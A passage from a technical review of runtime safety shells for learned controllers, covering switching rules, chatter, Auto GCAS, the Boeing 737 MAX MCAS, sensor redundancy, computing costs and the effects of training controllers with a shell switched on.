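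In the example with the stuck throttle, an unlatched shell returns control once the car has slowed to 4.7 m/s, because one step of full throttle would then use up slightly less than the remaining 0.7 metres. The faulty controller applies full throttle and uses up that distance. After the shell and the controller exchange control once more at very low speed, the car stops about 2 centimetres from the obstacle instead of 73.

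Rapid switching, or chatter, is worse when the car is following a moving vehicle. Suppose a lorry ahead travels at 20 m/s, and the shell keeps the 25-metre gap the car would need if the lorry stopped instantly. With the throttle stuck, each step of full braking gains about 2 metres of spare distance, which the controller uses up in the next two or three steps. The car therefore brakes fully for a tenth of a second nearly three times a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

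The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it. If the backup keeps control until the car has 5 metres to spare, it brakes for three steps and the learned controller then accelerates for about eight. This reduces takeovers to about one every 1.1 seconds, though each lasts three times as long.

A minimum waiting time between switches also limits chatter and can keep the plant stable, because two controllers that each work well alone can make it unstable if they alternate too quickly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes waiting times that let a disturbance die down between switches. Their design needs no fixed waiting time because it returns control when the plant enters a region where any pattern of switching is provably stable.

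None of these measures repairs a faulty controller. A designer could therefore count the takeovers and switch to the backup permanently after, say, the third within a minute. The Therac-25's limit of five pauses was a rule of this kind, but it was far too high for a machine that could give an overdose each time.

### What the backup aims for

A backup can continue the task, continue a reduced version of it, or bring the machine to a stop. Stopping suits most ground vehicles, if they can reach a safe place to stop, and aircraft that can land vertically.

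A fixed-wing aircraft's backup controller might fly a holding circle that is known to be clear. A spacecraft's backup might steer it into an orbit that never comes close to its neighbour. Hobbs and colleagues treat both as safe end states because the vehicle can repeat the same path without meeting an obstacle. The aircraft can circle only temporarily, though, because a pilot or an automated system must land it before the fuel runs out.

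Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, can take over and land the plane. AIN (2026), an aviation news magazine, reports that the system first activated in service on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. It engaged automatically when the cabin altitude rose above a safe level. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they left it engaged, and it landed the aircraft at an airport in Colorado. A backup that can land an aircraft is far more complex than one that brakes a car, so its designers have much more to verify.

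A backup that continues the task causes less disruption but must be more capable. For example, Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot keeps following its path during a takeover, using a conventional steering method instead of a neural network.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the US Air Force system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, is a takeover system that backs up a human pilot instead of a learned controller. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre started now. On the F-16, this manoeuvre is always to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. The system compares the predicted path with a stored terrain map, plus a safety buffer, and takes over when the two meet. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground.

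A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than one calculated for each situation. Pilots also trusted it more because it matched their training.

Hobbs and colleagues list the system's main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, which leaves them with no protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots do so. The system therefore doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, and can choose smaller buffers for low-level flying, which give less protection.

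The developers defined interference in terms of time available, which is the time left before a recovery would only just clear the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers concluded that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. For the car at 20 m/s, the 27.8-metre rule takes over with 0.14 seconds available and the 43-metre rule with 0.9 seconds. A similar study on the road could test whether drivers would accept a takeover with 0.9 seconds available.

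In the 2016 rescue, alerts had already failed because the student was unconscious. A recorded voice had called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor had three times ordered the student over the radio to recover. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. According to the same page, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Together, those figures imply that it could prevent almost three quarters of F-16 deaths.

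The laboratory is promoting its own technology and doesn't report how many takeovers were unnecessary. But the rescues happened in service, so they are stronger evidence than a simulation. They support takeovers only in a fairly favourable case, because the ground doesn't move and the aircraft carries a map of it.

### Letting the two sides exchange information

In the original Simplex design, the safe side monitors the complex controller and can override it. Neural Simplex (Phan and others, 2020) adds limited communication from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary takeovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) extends this communication to perception and makes it two-way.

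They start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a learned system drives and a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a conventional algorithm and a laser scanner. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, it would detect any obstacle at least 0.6 metres high from 40 metres away. Under the switching rule derived above, 40 metres would be enough for a car travelling at up to about 24 m/s.

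On its own, the safety layer can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops the car for objects beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the lane positions detected by the learned system. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. It can also send the position of a missed obstacle to the learned system, so that the learned system can try to plan a new route before the backup takes over.

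Safety standards normally forbid safety functions from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that a safety function can use such an output if the output neither feeds into the function being guarded nor depends on it. A guard for obstacle detection could therefore use lane detection, but not an earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault in that stage could disable both the detector and its guard.

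The researchers tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination. They replayed commands recorded on an empty road, so the learned system never reacted to an obstacle.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving alone | In all 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | None | 1 of 10 |
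| Synergistic Simplex | None | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in their own lane, the protected cars stopped in front of it and so never completed the route. In a different simulator, with a planner that could accept the safety layer's warnings, the car found a way past in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers haven't yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

The guarantee assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. Lane detection is the weak point, because an error there could lead the safety layer to ignore an obstacle directly ahead. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, and the lane error causes a crash by itself 20% of the time and misleads the safety layer half the time. Suppose also that an unguarded missed obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. The researchers' fault model then gives a crash risk of 20% with Perception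 Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no shell.

Bansal and colleagues exclude such double failures from both designs' guarantees. But their condition only requires that neither output feeds into the other. In the test system, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so glare or heavy rain could plausibly corrupt both outputs at once.

### Choosing among several backups

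A slow, cautious backup can often recover from more states than a fast one, but it takes longer. Jäger and colleagues let the shell select between the two. Their wheeled robot has to stay within 1 metre of the path it follows along a pavement. Both backups use the same steering method, but one drives at 1.0 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s.

The researchers calculated each backup's recovery regions in advance, separately for different bends in the path. During operation, the shell estimates how sharply the path ahead will bend and uses only the regions that apply, which gives the learned controller more freedom than a single region covering every bend. The learned controller keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. After a takeover, the shell can switch to the faster backup once the robot is inside that backup's region.

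In 4,000 idealised simulations, the robot never strayed more than 1 metre from the path, even though the shell checked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. Adding a second backup brought a small gain. With both available, the shell let the robot drift 0.44 metres on average before taking over, compared with 0.41 metres for the slow backup alone and 0.39 for the fast one. Recovery took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for the slow backup alone and 2.3 for the fast one.

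The look-ahead time mattered far more once the researchers tested a physical robot on circular paths, with deliberate steering faults:

| Look-ahead time | Takeovers | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

A look-ahead time that was sufficient in theory failed badly in practice because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. All three violations at 0.50 seconds came from the version with two backups. The researchers chose the longer times by trial, so the proof doesn't cover them. If the car's shell had to allow for 0.75 seconds of full throttle instead of 0.1, its switching distance at 20 m/s would rise from 27.8 to 47 metres.

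Only the final test used a learned controller, a neural network trained to copy a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, with the shell set to a 0.6-second lookahead, the network needed about one short takeover per run and the vehicle stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. That's encouraging, but three runs can't show how often rare failures would occur.

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes backups that run at different sampling rates, so that the shell can also stay within a limit on computing resources. Backups can also differ in the danger they avoid. An aircraft might need separate ones to avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, and these can conflict. For example, if a shell deals with the most urgent danger first, a climb away from the ground could take the aircraft into forbidden airspace. Hobbs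 and colleagues note that an integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids every danger, but costs more and takes longer to develop.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A takeover can cause an accident if the system that starts it acts on false data. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. This software followed a fixed rule rather than a learned one and was in effect a protective shell around the pilot.

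*Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023) explains how MCAS worked. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some situations they could push the nose up far enough for the wings to stall. If the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only the one on the pilot's side.

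On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, that sensor falsely showed a high angle. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it back up, and MCAS activated again. Eventually the stabiliser had moved so far that the elevator, the smaller tail surface connected to the control column, could no longer counteract it. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing hadn't mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

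The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It activates only once per event, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the elevator. Curran and colleagues object that this merely shifts default trust from the software to the pilot. In their simulations, a pilot who raised the nose too far could stall the aircraft despite the new MCAS. They propose software that cross-checks the sensors and decides each time whether the pilot or MCAS should have control. This could guard against mistakes by either one, but it would also give more authority to complicated software.

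### Sensors shared by the shell and the controller

The MCAS sensor fault caused a false takeover, but a fault in a shared sensor can also prevent a necessary one. In the first section's example, the radar reports 90 metres instead of 25, so the switching rule never triggers, and a proof that the backup can stop the car doesn't help.

One remedy is to give the shell its own sensor, but two sensors can only reveal a disagreement, not which of them is wrong. MCAS can stay inactive when its sensors disagree because a pilot can fly without it, but an inactive shell would leave a learned controller unguarded. The car's shell can instead use the shorter of the two distances, since an unneeded stop is usually less dangerous than a collision. An aircraft has no similarly safe choice between two angle-of-attack readings, because lowering the nose unnecessarily can fly it into the ground and failing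 to lower it when needed can let it stall.

Using the shorter of the two sensors' distance readings roughly doubles the rate of false alarms if both sensors have the same rate. It greatly reduces misses, but only if the sensors fail for different reasons. If each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.01% of the time. If a common cause such as fog accounts for a tenth of each sensor's misses, this rises to about 0.11%. A radar paired with a laser scanner is therefore likely to be better than two identical radars.

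The shell also needs to check its own inputs. Auto GCAS monitors its supporting systems because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Besides range checks, Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking whether each component is still sending its regular signal.

Designers can also bound the shell's authority to limit the harm from a false takeover. If the car's shell could brake at no more than 4 m/s², a false alarm would be less dangerous for the traffic behind. But the switching distance at 20 m/s would rise from 27.8 to 53.5 metres, and the car couldn't stop in time for an obstacle that appeared at 40 metres. A designer could instead allow full braking and let a human driver cancel it by pressing the accelerator, much as an F-16 pilot can interrupt Auto GCAS. The learned controller can't be given the same override, because it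 could then cancel takeovers that its own errors had made necessary.

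## What the interventions cost, and how to choose between them

Every intervention uses computing resources and disrupts normal operation. A takeover can save a car whose controller has failed, for example, but it is a nuisance if the controller was working properly. If safety were the only consideration, designers would nearly always choose the strongest intervention that works in time.

### Computation: why averages mislead

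The main computational demands of a shell are its longest running time in any control step, its memory use, its power consumption and the delay it adds between sensor and actuator. The longest running time matters more than the average because, in a real-time system, a correct command that arrives late can be as harmful as a wrong one.

Suppose the car's shell takes 5 milliseconds in 99% of steps and 150 milliseconds in the other 1%. With 100-millisecond steps, it misses its deadline once every 100 steps on average, or every ten seconds, even though its average time is only 6.45 milliseconds. If the car is at full throttle and keeps its old command while waiting for the shell, it uses up another 2.8 metres of spare distance.

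The slow steps can also be the dangerous ones. Wu and colleagues' shields, for example, took longer when they had to make a correction. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports that the optimisation in a barrier-function filter often had no solution near the safety boundary, where the filter matters most. An average over a long, uneventful drive can understate the delay at dangerous steps, because it mostly measures steps in which the shell had nothing to correct.

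Published timings are often incomplete. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) reports less than 5 milliseconds for its own filter. It also reports that a predictive controller finished within the sampling time on average, but notes that this timing covers only the optimisation and excludes the other delays of a real system. Tests on hardware are more convincing. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a filter on a real car took about 3 milliseconds and slowed the car before the turns while a driver tried to race around an oval track.

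Designers can often save time at runtime by calculating a table in advance and storing it in memory. The table can get very large, as it did for the two cars that Zhong and colleagues studied.

### Disruption: four measures that can disagree

Disruption is harder to define than computing time. Common measures are the share of time the shell intervenes, how much it changes the controller's commands, the number of tasks lost, and the number of unnecessary interventions.

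Suppose the learned controller keeps coasting towards the obstacle at 20 m/s. One shell brakes fully from 25 metres away, while another brakes half as hard from 50 metres. Both stop the car just in time.

| Measure | Brake at 8 m/s² from 25 m | Brake at 4 m/s² from 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time under intervention | 2.5 s | 5 s |
| Largest change to a command | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Change added up over time | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
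| Squared change added up over time | 160 m²/s³ | 80 m²/s³ |

Late braking scores better on the first measure, while early braking scores better on the second and fourth. They score the same on the third because both shells have to remove the same 20 m/s. A filter that makes the smallest change at each step tends to brake late. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) instead estimates the total future deviation from the controller's commands, so its filter can make a small correction early to avoid a large one later. The early correction is unnecessary if the controller was about to brake anyway.

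Designers can also count errors in the safe set itself. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* distinguishes a "false safe", an unsafe state that the shell treats as safe, from a "false unsafe", a safe state that it treats as unsafe. If the car's shell assumes 5 m/s² of braking on a dry road, every distance from 25 to 40 metres is a false unsafe at 20 m/s. If it assumes 8 m/s² on a wet road, the same distances are false safes. A false unsafe only reduces performance, but a false safe can cause a crash.

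For unneeded interventions, the length of each one matters as much as the number. The monitor from the earlier base-rate example triggers needlessly 3.6 times an hour. If each trigger stops the car for 60 seconds, the loss is

$$\frac{3.6 \times 60}{3600} = 6\%$$

of operating time. If each trigger causes a half-second correction, the affected time is only 1.8 seconds an hour, or 0.05%. The same monitor is therefore 120 times less disruptive by this measure when the designer chooses a shorter intervention.

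The share of time spent intervening doesn't measure how unpleasant or dangerous an intervention is. Half a second of full braking slows the car from 20 to 16 m/s. This delays the journey by only about 0.2 seconds, including the time to speed up again, but the driver behind may have to brake hard. A 60-second stop on a motorway causes a longer delay and puts the drivers behind in more danger.

### Four filters on one docking task

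Most studies test one intervention against no protection. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, compared four filters on the same simulated task. A spacecraft had to approach another from almost 10 km away, under a speed limit that fell as it got closer, from about 4.3 m/s at 1 km to 0.2 m/s at contact. The spacecraft's conventional controller ignored the limit.

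Each filter judged safety either by evaluating a formula or by simulating a backup manoeuvre, and it intervened either by switching to a backup command or by making the smallest safe change to the controller's command.

| How the filter judges safety | How it intervenes | Average computation | Behaviour at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Switches | 1.00 | Stayed on the limit |
| Formula | Smallest change | 3.25 | Corrected early and never touched the limit |
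| Simulated backup | Switches | 11.31 | Chattered between controllers |
| Simulated backup | Smallest change | 13.33 | Looked the same as with the formula |

All four kept the spacecraft safe. Simulating the backup took the most computation, even though the simulation covered only the next 5 seconds. Making the smallest change adds just 18% to the computation of a filter that already simulates a backup, and in this test it also avoided the chatter. It more than triples the computation of a filter that uses a formula.

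The figures are average run times relative to the fastest filter. Without worst-case times or times in milliseconds, they don't show whether a filter would finish within the car's control step. If the fastest took 0.1 milliseconds, the slowest would take 1.3 and fit easily, but if the fastest took 10, the slowest would take 133 and miss the deadline. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where processing power is scarce, and making the smallest change to the controller's command for operational use where the computer can handle the computation.

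### Other comparisons

The intervention that makes the smallest change doesn't always perform best. In *Safe Online Learning*, a barrier-function filter reduced safety violations but performed worse than a Simplex design that switched to a backup. The researchers attribute this partly to the optimisation problems described above, so the result may be due more to the difficulty of building a good barrier than to the principle of making the smallest change.

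*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares filters by the set of states in which they don't intervene. A larger set means fewer interventions with the same guarantee. The paper attributes many unneeded interventions to a test these filters share, which checks whether the backup would work from a state instead of whether the controller would stay safe.

Suppose the car is 26 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the controller is steering into an empty lane that it will reach in one second. Model predictive shielding simulates one more step under the controller, followed by the backup. After that step the car would be 24 metres from the obstacle, too close to stop in its lane, so the shell takes over. A method called gatekeeper also tries later switching times. The car could follow the controller for a second and then brake safely in the empty lane, so gatekeeper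 does not intervene.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. But gatekeeper requires more simulation. Looking up to two seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds can take 20 trial paths instead of one, though a computer can calculate them in parallel. The shell also has to predict what the controller will do, which is difficult when the controller is a network that steers from camera images, because the shell would have to predict the images too.

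Comparisons of this kind deserve some suspicion. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published comparisons of safe learning methods and found inconsistencies, such as some studies giving the safe methods easier starting conditions. Once they corrected these, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

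None of these comparisons includes an alert or a fixed limit, so ranking all five interventions requires combining results from different machines and tasks.

### Putting the network and the shell on one computer

If the shell shares a computer with the learned controller, a crash or a cyberattack on the controller's software could disable both. Using two computers avoids this but adds size, weight and power consumption. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) instead divided one computer with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that gives each part its own processor cores, memory and devices. The neural network ran under Linux in one part. The monitor and the backup controller ran in the other, and only that part could control the motors.

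In the first test, a network had to issue a new command every 4 milliseconds to balance a pendulum. The shell's part of the system used one of four processor cores and 256 megabytes of memory, while the network's part had three cores and 2 gigabytes. Over 10,000 samples, the shell's own operations took at most 13 microseconds per sample. The complete loop, including the network and the communication between the two parts, took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds.

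The slowest case left only 24 microseconds to spare. The test covered just 10,000 control periods, or 40 seconds, so a longer test might well have found a slower case. To allow for this, the design checks whether the network has delivered a fresh command and switches to the backup if it hasn't.

The tight schedule also weakened the safety check. Partly to save time, the monitor tested the present state instead of the predicted next one, so it could not guarantee a timely switch. The researchers never saw this cause a failure, but they advise designers to account for it.

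Their second test used a small rover that drove along a corridor and received a new command every 100 milliseconds. The shell limited the rover's speed near obstacles and stopped it if it came too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the shell triggered a stop within one control period. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the shell's limits let the rover finish the course without crashing.

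Communication between the two parts took 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of measurements, so the main burden of isolation was engineering work. The shell's part needed two cores in this case, and the team had to divide the sensors and ports between the two systems, which complicated testing. The team did not measure the extra power consumption. Three of the researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor, so an independent test would be useful.

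Practitioners also describe limited computing resources as a problem. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. One said, "You don't have that much compute power in the car," and suggested that the monitor might need a separate device. Monitoring can also make a system miss its timing requirements.

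The same interviewee said that passing detections through a second check lowers the share of real objects that the system reports. If a network detects 95% of pedestrians and the check confirms 98% of those detections, the system reports only about 93% of pedestrians. Another interviewee objected to moving all responsibility for safety from the network to the monitor. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they do show that the problems matter outside the laboratory.

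### Training with the shell switched on

A controller that trains with a safety filter or another shell can come to depend on it. If the car's controller receives a reward for arriving quickly and no penalty when the shell brakes, it could learn to stay at full throttle and leave the braking to the shell.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, and tested each one with and without the shell. These are the success rates for one learning algorithm with a shell that simulated a backup and switched to it:

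| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with shell | Success without shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Whether a controller came to depend on the shell was partly a matter of chance. The researchers repeated each training run with ten random seeds, and some controllers became dependent while others with the same settings did not. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out, and the researchers left open how large the penalty should be.

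In the paper's tests without a shell, the controllers that most reliably performed well had also trained without one and had been penalized for each safety violation. That works in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. If training has to be safe throughout, the paper recommends using a shell and penalizing the controller each time the shell intervenes.

Shells that used a formula and switched to a backup at the last moment produced the best controllers, while filters that changed the controller's actions as little as possible required more training data. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that these filters keep the controller from exploring freely near the boundary.

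*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related effect, in which a smallest-change filter moves every forbidden command to the edge of the permitted range. If the car is at 27 metres, where only commands from −8 to 0 are safe, and the controller tries commands spread evenly between −8 and +3, about 27% of its attempts end up at exactly 0. The controller therefore gets a lot of experience with coasting and less with everything else. Replacing forbidden commands with random safe ones spreads the experience more evenly, but makes the controller try commands it has already learned to avoid.

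*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a clear benefit from a shell. Its controllers chose each command and how long to wait before the next one. Without the shell, the average wait on three simulated tasks fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and control became much less accurate on two of them. The experiment removed the shell's interventions and the penalty for them together, so it can't separate their effects. According to the paper, the controllers can also take advantage of the shell's protection during operation, which is a kind of dependence.

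Dependence on the shell matters less if the shell is always on and working. But a controller that relies on the shell triggers many interventions even then, and it has no protection of its own when the shell fails. Designers can easily check for this dependence by testing the controller in simulation with the shell switched off.

### Unneeded braking on public roads

Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, is a shell that can take over for a few seconds. Unneeded braking can bother enough drivers to attract a regulator's attention. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking while driver-assistance features were on. That is about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the braking happened, because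 many drivers never complain and some complaints may be mistaken.

NHTSA's safety standard FMVSS 127, as published in 2024, required most new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking by September 2029. It includes two tests for unnecessary braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. In each test, the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any braking by the driver.

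These tests catch systems that mistake particular harmless objects for obstacles, but they are a poor measure of how often a system brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. A monitor that caused 3.6 unneeded interventions an hour at random moments would still pass a ten-second test 99% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 hours of driving (2.4 million kilometres at 80 km/h) without an unneeded intervention.

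### More parts to fail and more to attack

A shell is itself safety-critical software, and some kinds are hard to write. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that developers struggle to build shells by hand, scale them up and move them to other systems, especially when the shell is a filter that uses simulated backups to make the smallest change to the controller's command. The programme's team built a software framework to make this work easier.

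Furrer points out in *Cyber–Physical Systems* that attackers already have effective tools against AI systems, and a shell gives them one more target. He therefore wants a separate risk analysis for the shell. He also argues that any AI in a safety-critical shell must be able to explain its decisions, since an unexplained intervention can cause legal trouble even if it was correct. He considers the lack of binding laws and liability rules the biggest current obstacle to automatic intervention.

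An attacker could do more harm through a shell that has more authority. Suppose someone feeds the car's shell a false distance of 20 metres when the road ahead is clear. A shell that can only alert the driver will sound a false alarm, while one that can take over will stop the car in traffic. Isolating the shell, as Nesti and colleagues do, protects it from an attack on the network's software but not from a false sensor reading.

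### Choosing an intervention

For a given hazard, a designer can rule out every intervention that is too slow or too weak, then choose the least disruptive of the rest.

| Intervention | What it guarantees | Knowledge needed | Computation | Disruption when unneeded | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerting | Nothing, unless a person responds | Response times | Very little beyond the monitor | A distraction | The person is slow or ignores it |
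| Limiting | Commands stay within a range or rate | Suitable limits | A few comparisons | Weaker or slower response | The limit delays braking |
| Blocking | No forbidden action, if the model is right | Safety rule, model and replacement action | A quick check, after heavy preparation | An abrupt change, or a machine that gets stuck | The situation changes after the check |
| Correcting | The plant stays in the safe set, if the model is right | Model, and a safe set or backup manoeuvre | Optimisation or simulation in each step | Small but sometimes frequent changes | The filter finds no safe command |
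| Taking over | Recovery, if the switch comes in time | Backup controller and its recovery region | A formula or simulation, and a backup that is always ready | The task stops or slows down | The switch comes too late, or a false reading triggers it |

The guarantees for blocking, correcting and taking over all require an accurate state as well.

A shell can also combine several interventions and escalate from mild to strong. Dunlap and colleagues describe four stages. Plan A is the normal controller, and Plan B is a filter that intervenes only while necessary. If Plan B isn't enough, or an operator wants to investigate odd behaviour, Plan C hands control to a backup until a set condition is met. Plan D only tries to prevent the loss of the machine. For example, a spacecraft might point its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth, and wait for help.

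Escalation reduces disruption because mild interventions deal with many of the false alarms. But waiting to see whether a mild intervention works takes time. The shell can afford to wait only if

$$t_{\text{left}} > t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{strong}}$$

where t_left is the time until the last safe moment, t_wait is the time allowed for the mild intervention, and t_strong is the delay before the strong one takes effect.

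Suppose the car is coasting at 20 m/s. With the 0.35-second delay, the shell has to trigger full braking by the time the obstacle is 32 metres away. To give the driver 2.5 seconds to respond before that, it has to issue the alert at least 82 metres from the obstacle. If the obstacle only comes into view at 60 metres, the shell can wait at most 1.4 seconds for the driver. If it waited the full 2.5 seconds, it would start the takeover 10 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at almost 19 m/s (68 km/h).

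Some mild interventions gain time instead. If the controller in this example commands full throttle at 60 metres, the car leaves the safe set after 1.2 seconds. If the shell blocks the throttle immediately, the car takes 1.75 seconds to leave it, so the shell can alert the driver as it blocks the throttle and still brake at 32 metres if the driver does nothing.

Auto GCAS worked in parallel with the warnings in this way during the F-16 rescue. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first spoken warning came at just over 11,000 feet, and the automatic recovery began at about 9,000 feet. The aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so the pilot had about two seconds to respond before the recovery began without any pilot input. At that rate, the aircraft would have fallen through the height left after the recovery in little more than three seconds.
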